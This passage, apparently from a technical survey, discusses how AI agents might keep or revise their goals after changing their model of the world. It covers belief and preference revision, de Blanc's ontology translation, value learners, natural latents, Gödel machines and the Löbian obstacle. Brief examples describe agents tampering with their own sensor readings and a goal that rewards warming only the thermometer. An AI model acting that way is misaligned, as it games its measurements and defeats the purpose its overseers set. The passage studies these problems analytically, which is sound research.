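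The answer can also depend on the measure. Suppose a commuter gives rain and a late train a probability of 2/3 each and thinks they are independent. New forecasts lower both probabilities to 1/2. The smallest change as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps them independent, so the probability of both rain and a late train is 1/4. Another common measure adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the four combinations. The smallest change by that measure makes the joint probability 5/18, so the commuter now believes that rain and late trains tend to go together.

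Both measures compare probabilities for the same set of possibilities. Diaconis and Zabell end by asking how someone who realizes that they need a larger set can extend their old probabilities while changing them as little as possible. They found methods for special circumstances but no general theory. An agent that changes its ontology faces this problem with its goals as well.

### Whether having a belief is a reason to keep it

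The search for small changes rests on the assumption that people may keep a belief until something counts against it. Philosophers call this epistemic conservatism. Gilbert Harman defended it in a 1986 book, partly on the grounds that people forget most of their evidence. If they had to drop every belief whose support they could no longer trace, they would have very few left.

David Christensen and other critics reply that a belief is no more likely to be true because it is one's own. Suppose two jurors have the same evenly balanced evidence, but one already believes the defendant is guilty and the other believes the opposite. If having a belief were a reason to keep it, both could keep theirs, although neither has better evidence. Critics can also explain why people may trust beliefs whose grounds they have forgotten. Such a belief can be a sign that they once had good evidence, and that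 is their reason for keeping it.

The objection about truth doesn't carry over to goals if goals are neither true nor false. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, defends conservatism about preferences on other grounds. It takes effort to work out a revision and then to live by it, as in overcoming an addiction. A preference can also preserve the result of reasoning that its owner has forgotten. And people need stable preferences to make long-term plans and, perhaps, to remain who they are.

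Most of these reasons are instrumental. The arguments that revision takes resources and that an agent may forget its reasons would matter little to an agent that could revise itself without using resources and remembered all its reasoning. Grüne-Yanoff's appeal to identity is different, since it applies only if personal identity is valuable in itself. That condition comes closest to Ngo's idea that goals deserve some protection beyond their usefulness.

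### Revising preferences

In 1995 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adapted the AGM approach to preferences. In such models, the input is a new preference instead of new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of someone who tires of mustard A and comes to like mustard C better. The input is the sentence "C is better than A", which doesn't determine where mustard B, previously ranked between them, should now go.

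In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021), the agent must accept the new preference at face value, whether it comes from a moral commitment or from a user's instructions. Suppose an agent prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, and must then accept that 3 is better than 1. The three comparisons would form a cycle, so it must give up at least one of the old ones. If it keeps "1 over 2", the new order is 3, 1, 2. If it keeps "2 over 3", the order is 2, 3, 1. If it has no reason to favor either comparison, it gives up both.

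The agent therefore needs a ranking of its own comparisons, which serves as the entrenchment ordering. Haret and Wallner prove that any revision method that satisfies four AGM-like postulates behaves as if it followed such a ranking. They do not try to determine which ranking is right.

Their result has a restriction that AGM lacks. Suppose the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and the agent most wants to keep "1 over 2", then "2 over 3", then "3 over 4". If it must accept that 4 is better than 1, it keeps the first two comparisons and gives up "3 over 4". If it must also accept that 3 is better than 1, it can no longer keep the first two together, so it gives up "2 over 3" and can then keep "3 over 4", the comparison it valued least. Haret and Wallner therefore apply two of their postulates only when the additional demand does not interfere in this way.

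Grüne-Yanoff asks what the smallest change of preference would be. Someone who ranks four restaurants in the order A, B, C, D might come to prefer C to A. Twelve new orders would put C above A, and these four show how the measures' results differ.

| New order | Pairs reversed | Restaurants moved to a new position on the scale | Total places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, A, D | 2 | 1 | 4 |
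| B, C, D, A | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C, B, A, D | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The middle column counts how many restaurants need a new score. The diner only has to lower A's score below D's to get the third order. The last column compares places before and after, so it also counts the restaurants that move up as a result. Swapping A and C is one of the smallest changes by the last measure but not by the others. Grüne-Yanoff favors counting reversed pairs, because each reversed pair is a judgment the person has to give up.

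Even a good count of changes may not capture a reason for a larger change. If A and B have similar food because both have a Pakistani chef, someone who comes to prefer C to A may have reason to prefer C to B too. Grüne-Yanoff treats this as a legitimate exception, since conservatism rules out only unnecessary changes.

A change in belief alone can also change a preference. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities will stop preferring it if she comes to believe that fluoride does nothing. In Jeffrey's model of such cases, the values of complete possible worlds stay fixed, and only their probabilities change. If $D$ counted her new choice of toothpaste, it would wrongly register a change of goal. A measure of goal preservation should therefore compare the things an agent values for their own sake.

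One large difference between all these models and Ngo's question is that the models leave out any pressure towards simplicity. An agent in these models revises its preferences only when it has to accept something new, whereas Ngo's agent may revise its values without any new input, just because a simpler set is available.

### Setting a price on distance

In *Value systematization*, Ngo calls simplicity and conservatism "meta-values". The previous section's formula, $K(G')+\lambda\,D(G,G')$, is the simplest way to trade them off.

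To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and wants as much air in it as possible. It then learns that air is a mixture of nitrogen, oxygen and small amounts of other gases. It has three candidates for a new goal. It can pursue the exact mixture, which takes 40 bits to describe and is at distance 0 from the old goal. It can pursue "gas", at 8 bits and distance 6, or "matter", at 3 bits and distance 20. (The example assumes that the agent can already match its old concept of air with the new ones.)

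| $\lambda$ (bits per unit of distance) | Exact mixture | "Gas" | "Matter" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 9.2 | 7 | "Matter" |
| 1 | 40 | 14 | 23 | "Gas" |
| 6 | 40 | 44 | 123 | Exact mixture |

"Matter" is 5 bits shorter than "gas" but 14 units further away, so it wins only if $\lambda$ is below 5/14, or about 0.36. The exact mixture is 32 bits longer than "gas" but 6 units closer, so it wins if $\lambda$ is above 32/6, or about 5.3. "Gas" wins in between. The goal therefore changes in jumps. If $\lambda$ falls from 0.37 to 0.35, the agent switches from "gas", at distance 6, to "matter", at distance 20.

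Some compromises are not selected at any value of $\lambda$. Suppose "nitrogen and oxygen" takes 30 bits and is at distance 3. It scores better than "gas" only if $\lambda$ is above 7.3, and better than the exact mixture only if $\lambda$ is below 3.3, so it can't beat both. But an agent with a hard constraint, which looks for the simplest goal within distance 3, would choose it.

The agent may also reconsider later and measure distance from its latest goal. Whether it then drifts depends on the kind of distance. For ordinary distances, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so "gas" and "matter" must be at least 14 units apart. An agent that chose "gas" at $\lambda=1$ will keep that goal, because switching to "matter" would save only 5 bits.

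Squared distances lack this property, and so does Kullback–Leibler divergence, which behaves much like a squared distance when changes are small. If 6 and 20 are the squares of distances along a line, the step from "gas" to "matter" measures only about 4.1. The total for "matter" is then 3 + 4.1 = 7.1, which is lower than the 8 for keeping "gas", so the agent switches to a goal that it rejected when it started from "air". A hard limit on each change gives no lasting protection either if the agent measures it from its current goal, because enough small steps can cover any distance.

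### Three ways to measure the distance

The distances of 6 and 20 were assumptions. An agent could calculate $D$ from its behavior, from its ranking of outcomes or from the length of a description, and the goal it chooses depends on which of these it uses. The units of $\lambda$ differ between the rows below, so the ranges mainly show which goals the agent can choose for some value of $\lambda$.

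| Distance from "air" | "Gas" | "Matter" | "Matter" wins | "Gas" wins | Exact mixture wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differ, out of 100 | 0 | 5 | below 1 | above 1 | never |
| Comparisons that change, out of 6 | 3 | 5 | below 2.5 | 2.5 to 10.7 | above 10.7 |
| Bits to describe the new goal, given the old | 8 | 3 | below 12.3 | never | above 12.3 |
| Bits to recover the old goal from the new | 32 | 37 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

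To measure the change in behavior, suppose the agent expects to make 100 decisions and air is the only gas within its reach. The goal of "gas" then leads to the same decisions as "air", while "matter" leads to different decisions in the five cases where the agent could let in water. By this measure "gas" preserves the old goal perfectly, so the agent has no reason to use the longer description. If somebody later delivers cylinders of carbon dioxide, the agent may fill the greenhouse with it.

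A ranking can include outcomes the agent never expects to meet. The greenhouse could be full of air, carbon dioxide or water, or it could be empty. The old goal ranks air first and is indifferent among the other three. "Gas", measured by volume, ranks air and carbon dioxide equally, above water and emptiness, which changes three of the six comparisons. "Matter", measured by mass, ranks water first, then carbon dioxide, air and emptiness, which changes five. The exact mixture can now come out closest to the old goal, but the count depends on which outcomes are listed. Adding a dozen other gases would make "gas" look much further from "air".

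Description length seems to avoid the need for a list, but using it in a term meant to protect the old goal gives simple goals a further advantage. Let $K(G'\mid G)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the new goal when given the old one. The program can ignore the old goal and produce the new one from scratch, so this distance is at most $K(G')$ plus a small constant. The table uses that upper limit. A simple new goal is then close to any old goal, however different the two are, and "matter" beats "gas" at any $\lambda$.

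The reverse distance, $K(G\mid G')$, is the amount of information an agent would need to get its old goal back. "Matter" supplies at most 3 of the 40 bits, which leaves at least 37, and "gas" leaves at least 32. With those lower limits and $\lambda=1$, the formula becomes

$$K(G')+K(G\mid G')$$

This has the same form as the rule for beliefs, which adds the length of a theory to the length of the data when encoded with that theory. Here the old goal is the data, as in Ngo's comparison of existing values with evidence. The rule for beliefs suggests setting $\lambda$ to 1.

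At that value, however, all three candidates total 40 bits. The exact mixture is already the shortest description of the old goal, so an agent that adopts a simpler principle needs all the bits it saves for the corrections that recover "air". An agent that stores those corrections still has its old goal. It gains by dropping them only if $\lambda$ is below 1, meaning that it values a bit of its old goal less than a bit of simplicity.

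## Carrying a goal into a new picture of the world

The greenhouse agent in the previous section already knew which gases its old concept of air corresponded to. An agent that has just changed its ontology may not know what its old concepts correspond to, and until it finds out, it can't tell whether a new goal is close to its old one. Some theorists therefore treat goal preservation as a translation problem. On this view, the agent keeps its goal if it finds the right counterpart in its new model of the world for whatever the goal referred to.

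De Blanc calls the agent's problem an ontological crisis. His example, from the first section, is an agent whose temperature goal refers to atoms that its new quantum model may not contain. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to percepts. So do the agents that Wyeth and Hutter describe, because their goals refer only to actions and percepts. But anyone who wanted such an agent to keep a room warm would have to decide in advance how warm the room is after every possible sequence of percepts. De Blanc would rather let programmers state the goal in a simple ontology they understand. Before anyone switched the agent on, a fixed procedure would translate the goal into every other ontology the agent might come to accept.

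### Translating between two models

His procedure works on models with a finite list of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. In each round, the agent's action $x$ and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, which are listed in a table $T^x$. The next state then determines the probabilities of what the agent senses, which are listed in a table $A$. The old model (subscript 0) and the new one (subscript 1) have to share the same actions and sensations.

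The translation $\phi$ matches each new state $s$ with a probability distribution over old states $s'$. The value of a new state is then an average of old values:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on how the two models work, and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models have the same structure, $\phi$ should pair their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. He therefore looks for a second map $\psi$ in the opposite direction and tests how well each model can imitate the other. To imitate the new model, the agent translates a new state into the old model, applies an action there and translates the result back. The best pair of maps minimizes

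$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where each $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for all the states in a table. The first half of the formula measures how badly the old model imitates the new one, and the second half measures the reverse.

### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

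A simple search program started from random maps and improved them little by little. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the map below is the best from ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying the map to an invented goal that values the four old places at 0, 2, 6 and 10.

| New place | Old counterpart | Value if only the right end counts | Value under the invented goal |
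|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | place 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | place 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | place 2 (probability 0.503) or place 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 4 |
| 4 | place 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | place 4 | 1 | 10 |

The agent should therefore walk to the new right end, which is also the intuitive answer. De Blanc mentions a less plausible alternative, in which the agent stops one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected. The sensor readings alone are enough to reject this, because the agent sees neither end in the fourth of five places but is certain to see the right end in the fourth of four. A map that matched these two places would give probability 0 to what the agent sees, and the divergence would be infinite.

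The movements can't match perfectly. In the new model, a step right from the second place leads to the third. If the agent makes this prediction through the old model, the third place gets a probability of 0.283 and the fourth gets 0.715. This mismatch adds $\log_2(1/0.283)$, or about 1.8 bits, to the total.

De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly restores it. This is true for the ends of the corridor and fairly accurate for the old second place, which comes back as itself with probability 0.85, but hardly true for the new middle place, where the probability is 0.28. An agent that wanted to stand in the middle one of five places would largely lose that goal if it went back to believing there were four.

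De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and admits it is impractical for large models. He leaves open how to handle new sensors, time steps of different lengths and continuous quantities. Temperature is continuous, so the method doesn't yet cover the example that motivates it.

The method also chooses the map without considering the goal, so the agent can't prefer a translation because it makes the goal easy to achieve. But it weights every state equally, so a poor match for the one state the agent cares about counts no more than an equally poor match elsewhere.

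### Goals stated as descriptions

De Blanc's programmers write their goal for a particular first model. Hibbard considers an agent that has no model at first and has to learn one, so nobody can yet say which part of it the goal should refer to. His agent calculates utility in two steps. From its history $h$ it infers the program $q$ that best explains its observations, and then it scores the hidden states $z$ of that program, weighted by their probability:

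$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The designers supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", along with Smith's address, photographs of him and recordings of his voice. An algorithm then looks for the part of the agent's learned model that fits the description. If the agent later learns a better model, it keeps the description, but the description may fit a different part of the new model. If it does, the agent's goal changes.

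Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from his mental picture of them. An agent like this has less reason to deceive itself. In one of his examples, the agent gets a utility of 1 in each round in which its action matches a hidden variable. Its sensors show two other variables that reveal the hidden one, and it can replace their readings with any values. An agent that valued the readings themselves would replace them, but Hibbard's agent leaves its sensors alone because the pattern it relies on has a 1 percent chance of breaking in each round, and without real readings it would have to guess. But he notes that this incentive to keep observing disappears if the world is fully predictable and the agent has already learned how it works.

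Matching the description to the model is the hard part, and Hibbard assumes that somebody will supply an algorithm for it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two ways matching can fail for an AI built to produce diamonds. The programmers can define carbon atoms by their protons and protons by their quarks, but they may not know what quarks are made of. Or they may know exactly what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the AI's model. Hibbard concedes that a description may match nothing, or several things. If nothing matches, his agent either fails or keeps learning in case something matches later.

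### Candidate goals weighted by evidence

Designers who can't write down one correct goal might give the agent several candidates and let it learn which is right. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls such an agent a value learner. He proposes it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, whose goal of collecting reward does not match what people want. The agent gives each action $a$ the value

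$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ is a possible complete history. The agent scores each history by every candidate utility function $U$, and weights the candidates by how probable they would be given the evidence in that history.

*Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can bring someone a sandwich at work or at home. Suppose the drone gives a probability of 0.6 to the candidate on which the customer wants it at work and 0.4 to the one for home, and a delivery to the right place is worth 10. Flying straight to the workplace is worth 6. If a phone call would settle the question at a cost of 1, calling first is worth 9, so the drone calls. (An agent that can influence the customer's answer raises a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

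Dewey's formula scores histories of observations and actions, so in principle it is as safe from ontological crises as AIXI's. But the candidate utility functions that people could write down would mostly refer to things in the world, such as rooms, atoms and sandwiches.

Suppose a value learner controls the heating in a room and knows only classical physics. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the goal of keeping the room's atoms at the average energy that corresponds to 20 degrees, 0.3 to the same goal for 22 degrees, and 0.1 to the goal of making the thermometer show 20. It then adopts a model without atoms, in which the first two goals no longer assign a value to anything. If its program treats a missing value as 0, only the third goal affects how it scores plans. The agent then acts as if it were certain of a goal to which it gives a probability of only 0.1, and warming just the thermometer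 while the room stays cold scores as well as heating the room to 20 degrees. Discarding the first two goals and rescaling the third's probability to 1 leads to the same behavior.

A value learner therefore has to translate all its candidate goals, including the ones it considers improbable, and the rules that connect evidence to them. De Blanc's map could translate the candidates in simple cases. Because the map works by averaging, translating each candidate and then taking the weighted average gives the same result as translating the weighted average directly.

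### Concepts that carry over

De Blanc, Hibbard and Dewey leave open whether a good translation exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that one must exist under certain conditions. A latent is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain observations. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities to a pair of observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with quite different latents. Alice and Bob could also be the same agent before and after a change of ontology.

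Each agent's latent has to account for everything the two observations have in common. Once the agent knows the latent, learning one observation gives it no further information about the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. A second condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone be enough to work out the latent:

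$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that any latent Bob uses will determine hers, as long as his also satisfies mediation. This is because each observation reveals Alice's latent, so her latent is something the observations have in common, and Bob's latent contains everything the observations have in common.

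The converse also holds, so a translation is guaranteed exactly when these conditions are met. Bob could use the first observation, $X_1$, as his latent, because once he knows $X_1$, it gives him no further information about $X_2$. He must then be able to work out Alice's latent from $X_1$ alone. He could also have used $X_2$, so he must be able to work out her latent from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

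Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no information about that of the other, because molecular motion is chaotic. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

Suppose that Alice's latent is the temperature together with whether the first portion contains an even number of molecules. This satisfies mediation but not redundancy, since nobody can tell from the other portion whether that number is even. Bob may have a good model of the gas that leaves this information out. Alice can state a goal about temperature in Bob's terms, but she has no guarantee that she can do the same for a goal that also requires an even number of molecules.

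The theorem also applies when the two conditions hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. She can nearly always infer the majority in the first batch from the second, which on average leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

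### When predictions change too

The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the two observations, but an agent usually changes its ontology because its old predictions were wrong. De Blanc's agent, for example, starts at the left end of the corridor and takes three steps to the right. Its old model gives probability 1 to seeing the right end now and its new model gives probability 0, so the theorem does not apply to observations like this one.

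But it requires agreement on only two observations, and the agent's models may still agree on two. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose a direction and then takes eleven steps that way. Both models predict that it will see the same end after the tenth step as after the eleventh, with a probability of one half for each end. "Which end the agent is at" is a natural latent for these two observations, because either one reveals it and, once it is known, neither gives any more information about the other. The agent can therefore be sure that its goal of standing at the right-hand end has a counterpart in the new model. It has no similar guarantee for "the third place from the left".

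To use this in advance, an agent would have to base its goals on predictions that later theories will confirm, without knowing those theories. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts are likely to outlast their theories.

Two models' predictions may also agree only approximately, as those of general relativity and Newton's theory do for a falling stone. Wentworth conceded in an online reply to readers of *Natural Latents* that the theorems don't always hold under small disagreements of this kind, although a version based on Solomonoff's theory does. The gas example has a further difficulty, because its two observations are the detailed states of the gas, and a change from classical to quantum physics alters what a detailed state is. To apply the theorem across that change, both models would have to describe something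 they share, such as long records from instruments in two places.

Natural latents do not always exist, and the things people care about may not be natural latents. One reader pointed out that ordinary sensors often do not determine the things people value. A friend's smile and tone of voice may leave some doubt about whether the friend is happy. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a looser kind of natural latent exists, one that each observation need not determine exactly, the stricter kind exists too. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof, so the problem is still open.

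Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) applies a similar idea to whole systems of concepts. It covers models with many latents, each of which helps explain some of the observations. A good model lets the agent describe any set of observations using only the latents relevant to it, with little superfluous information. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates this with 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. A model with one latent for each cluster and each larger group does well, while one that generates all 36 points from a single long list of numbers does badly because the agent needs the whole list to describe even one point.

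If two models of the same observations are both perfect by this standard, each concept in one, together with the more general concepts above it, determines the matching combination in the other. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives weaker conditions under which a few concepts in one model jointly determine each concept in the other. An agent might then have to restate a goal about one old concept in terms of several new ones.

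Condensation compares two ways of organizing the same probabilities, so it does not remove the difficulty that arises when predictions change. Eisenstat would also like less artificial examples than his dice. A version that measures information by program length has trouble even with coins. Demski (2026) explains in *Condensation and Relevance* that a single toss takes at least one bit to record, even if heads has a probability of 0.99999. Knowing the bias therefore does not shorten the record of any one toss, and the concept of bias has no use in the theory unless somebody first groups the tosses together.

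### Goals with no counterpart

Chemists once believed that burning objects give off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the amount of phlogiston in a certain room, and then learns the oxygen theory, which has no such substance. De Blanc's method, applied to finite models of the two theories, would still produce a map, because it has to match every new state with some mixture of old ones. The total divergence might be large, and the agent could take that as a warning, but the method has no threshold above which the agent should conclude that phlogiston has no counterpart.

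In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, Gillis argues that some utility functions do not correspond to anything in physics, and that a mind with such a function would neither achieve its aims nor process information in a meaningful way. The first claim seems right, but the second doesn't follow for an agent like AIXI, whose beliefs do not depend on its goal. It could keep predicting the world accurately with no reason to prefer one action to another.

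The agent could drop the goal. If it has other goals, it can devote its resources to those. If it has no others, dropping this one matters only if the old theory is true after all, which is improbable. The medieval believer whose goal was to reach heaven is in this situation.

The agent could also reinterpret the goal. Phlogiston theorists thought that fuel was rich in phlogiston, and that air which puts out a flame was saturated with it. So the agent might decide that it wants fuel in the room and bring in charcoal, or decide that it wants air that puts out flames and pump out the oxygen. If it could easily find out which reading is right, it would do better to find out before acting, like the drone that calls first.

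London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under broad conditions, an agent has strictly higher expected utility if it refines its values before acting. They conclude that rational choice has two stages, refining and then maximizing. This gives the agent reason, by its own standards, to reinterpret its goal carefully. In the phlogiston case, though, it's unclear what the agent would learn by doing so. If it is working for somebody, it can ask which reading they meant, as a value learner would. But if the goal is entirely its own, nothing in the old theory favors either reading, and the agent may have to choose on other grounds, possibly simplicity.

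The agent could also leave its goal in the old terms, using its new model to make predictions and its old one to assign value. People arguably do something like this when they learn physics but still care about pain and friendship without working out which movements of particles these are. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) asks whether anyone could lock an agent's ontology without damaging its ability to learn. Locking only the concepts its values use would seem to avoid that problem. However, *Ontological crisis* warns that an AI that keeps using its old preferences could, in the worst case, pose an existential risk.

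An agent that keeps the old terms still has to translate. After three steps from the left end, the old four-place model implies that the agent is at the right end and can see it. In fact, the agent sees neither end. The old model gives this observation a probability of 0, so there is no old state left for the utility function to score. The agent has to choose between two translations. It can go by the number of steps and stop one place short of the end, or go by what it sees and take another step.

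Finally, an agent with enough computing power could simulate the world it used to believe in and fill a simulated room with simulated phlogiston. The simulation would follow the old theory exactly, and the agent now believes there is no real phlogiston for it to neglect. But the agent wanted phlogiston in a particular room, and the old theory doesn't cover computers, so the agent can't use it to decide whether a simulated room would count.

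## Changing oneself only with proof

An agent that can state its goal in its current ontology still has to work out which changes to itself would serve that goal. Everitt and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that their agents know exactly what every rewrite does. The doctor in the first section had to rely on probabilities. A stricter agent would change itself only after proving that the change serves its present goal, so it would reject any improvement that it could not prove to be one.

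### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described such an agent in detail. Its initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for useful ways to rewrite the whole program, including the searcher itself. The program also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function $u$, which is typically the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life.

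The searcher runs short programs that write proofs. It assigns each program a probability $P$, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase $i$, it runs every program whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P$ steps. For example, a program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and up to 128 steps in phase 10.

The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

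$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at time } t) \;>\; u(\text{keep running the present program at time } t)$$

It does not have to calculate either value. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the change, whatever the total reward is.

The right-hand side covers everything the present program might do later, including finding a better rewrite. Suppose the machine would earn 80 if it never changed, and rewrite A would raise this to 90. If it keeps searching, it will find rewrite B and earn 100, even after accounting for the time spent on the extra search. Keeping the present program is then worth 100, so the condition is false for A, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and waits for B. Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that carrying it out is better than waiting for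 any alternative the searcher would produce later, though a better program may exist that the searcher would never find.

The machine forgoes any rewrite whose value it can't prove with the time and memory it has. It couldn't prove the value of some rewrites even with unlimited resources. Suppose a rewrite would increase the reward in every future round, but would lose everything if a program searching for a contradiction in the machine's axioms ever found one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never finds one and the rewrite is an improvement. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency, so the machine never makes the change.

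Schmidhuber is not worried by such cases, because humans can't do much either if no proof exists. But people accept many improvements without proof. For example, an engineer who replaces a pump has usually just seen the new model work elsewhere.

### Löb's theorem and the weaker successor

After a rewrite, the new program may rewrite itself again whenever it finds a proof. Schmidhuber considers it a strength of his design that a proof in favor of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to. But to give such a proof, the machine may have to show that whatever its successor proves useful really is useful. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that a theorem of logic obstructs this step, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

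Suppose an agent uses a formal system $T$, and takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves "if I do $b$, the goal will be met". It considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. It can't go through the successor's actions one by one, because it wants a successor that will think of things it can't think of itself. It has to argue in general terms: the successor will act only on what $T$ proves, and what $T$ proves is true, so the successor's actions will meet the goal. The second step of this argument requires $T$ to prove, for every relevant sentence $\varphi$,

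$$\mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)\to\varphi$$

which means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". Löb's theorem is that $T$ can prove this only for sentences it proves anyway:

$$T\vdash\big(\mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)\to\varphi\big)\ \Longrightarrow\ T\vdash\varphi$$

The proof uses a self-referring sentence $\psi$, which $T$ can show to be equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$".

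1. If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$".
2. In that case $T$ can also verify that it has proved $\psi$, so it proves $\varphi$.
3. $T$ can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$".
4. If $T$ trusts its own proofs of $\varphi$, it can shorten this to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". This is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ has now proved $\psi$.
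5. By steps 1 and 2, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

Now let $\varphi$ be "0 = 1". If $T$ could prove that its own proofs of "0 = 1" are trustworthy, it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) draws the same conclusion about self-verification in general. So the agent can trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it can already prove this itself.

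An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$. The last agent can't approve a successor in this way. Starting from $T_{1000}$ only makes the chain longer. Each successor may be faster than its predecessor, but it can't prove some truths that its predecessor could. An agent that won't accept this loss has to reject every upgrade that would let its successor act on new proofs.

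### Three ways round the obstacle

A technique called parametric polymorphism lets an agent and its successor use the same axioms. These contain a symbol $\kappa$ for some whole number that they do not specify, and they allow a limited form of trust:

$$\kappa>0\ \to\ \big(\mathrm{Prov}_T(\ulcorner\varphi(\kappa)\urcorner)\to\varphi(\kappa-1)\big)$$

If the successor proves that its plan is safe for $\kappa$ steps, the agent may conclude that the plan is safe for $\kappa-1$ steps. The same rule works for every value of $\kappa$, so the axioms don't have to be rewritten for each generation. But the trust shrinks by one step each time, so the method suits goals that will be met or missed within a limited number of steps, and not a goal such as never letting a reservoir run dry.

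A different approach is to give up certainty. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. In the same year Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that such an agent can have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, as long as it never knows them exactly:

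$$a<P(\varphi)<b\ \Longrightarrow\ P\big(a<P(\varphi)<b\big)=1$$

The sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1" shows why an agent cannot know its own probabilities exactly. If the agent knew that its probability for the sentence was 1, it would know that the sentence was false, and if it knew that the probability was lower, it would know that the sentence was true. Under the weaker principle, the agent can give the sentence a probability of 1. It is then certain that this probability is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on, but it never concludes that it is exactly 1. This is a tiny loss of self-knowledge. The greater drawback is that no real computer could run the scheme, as Demski and colleagues point out.

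Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements, and it sets the prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This requirement is weaker than the usual standard of rational belief, which is that no bookmaker can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. To meet the usual standard, an agent would have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

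Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner comes to trust its later self. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 70 percent, it gives the statement about 70 percent or more under that supposition. It can do this without a proof that its future reasoning is sound. But the theorem describes what happens in the long run and guarantees nothing about a particular day. Demski and colleagues note that the early beliefs of a logical inductor can be almost anything, so an agent that has to decide on an upgrade now doesn't know whether it has been thinking long enough for the result to hold.

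### Agents that choose not to change

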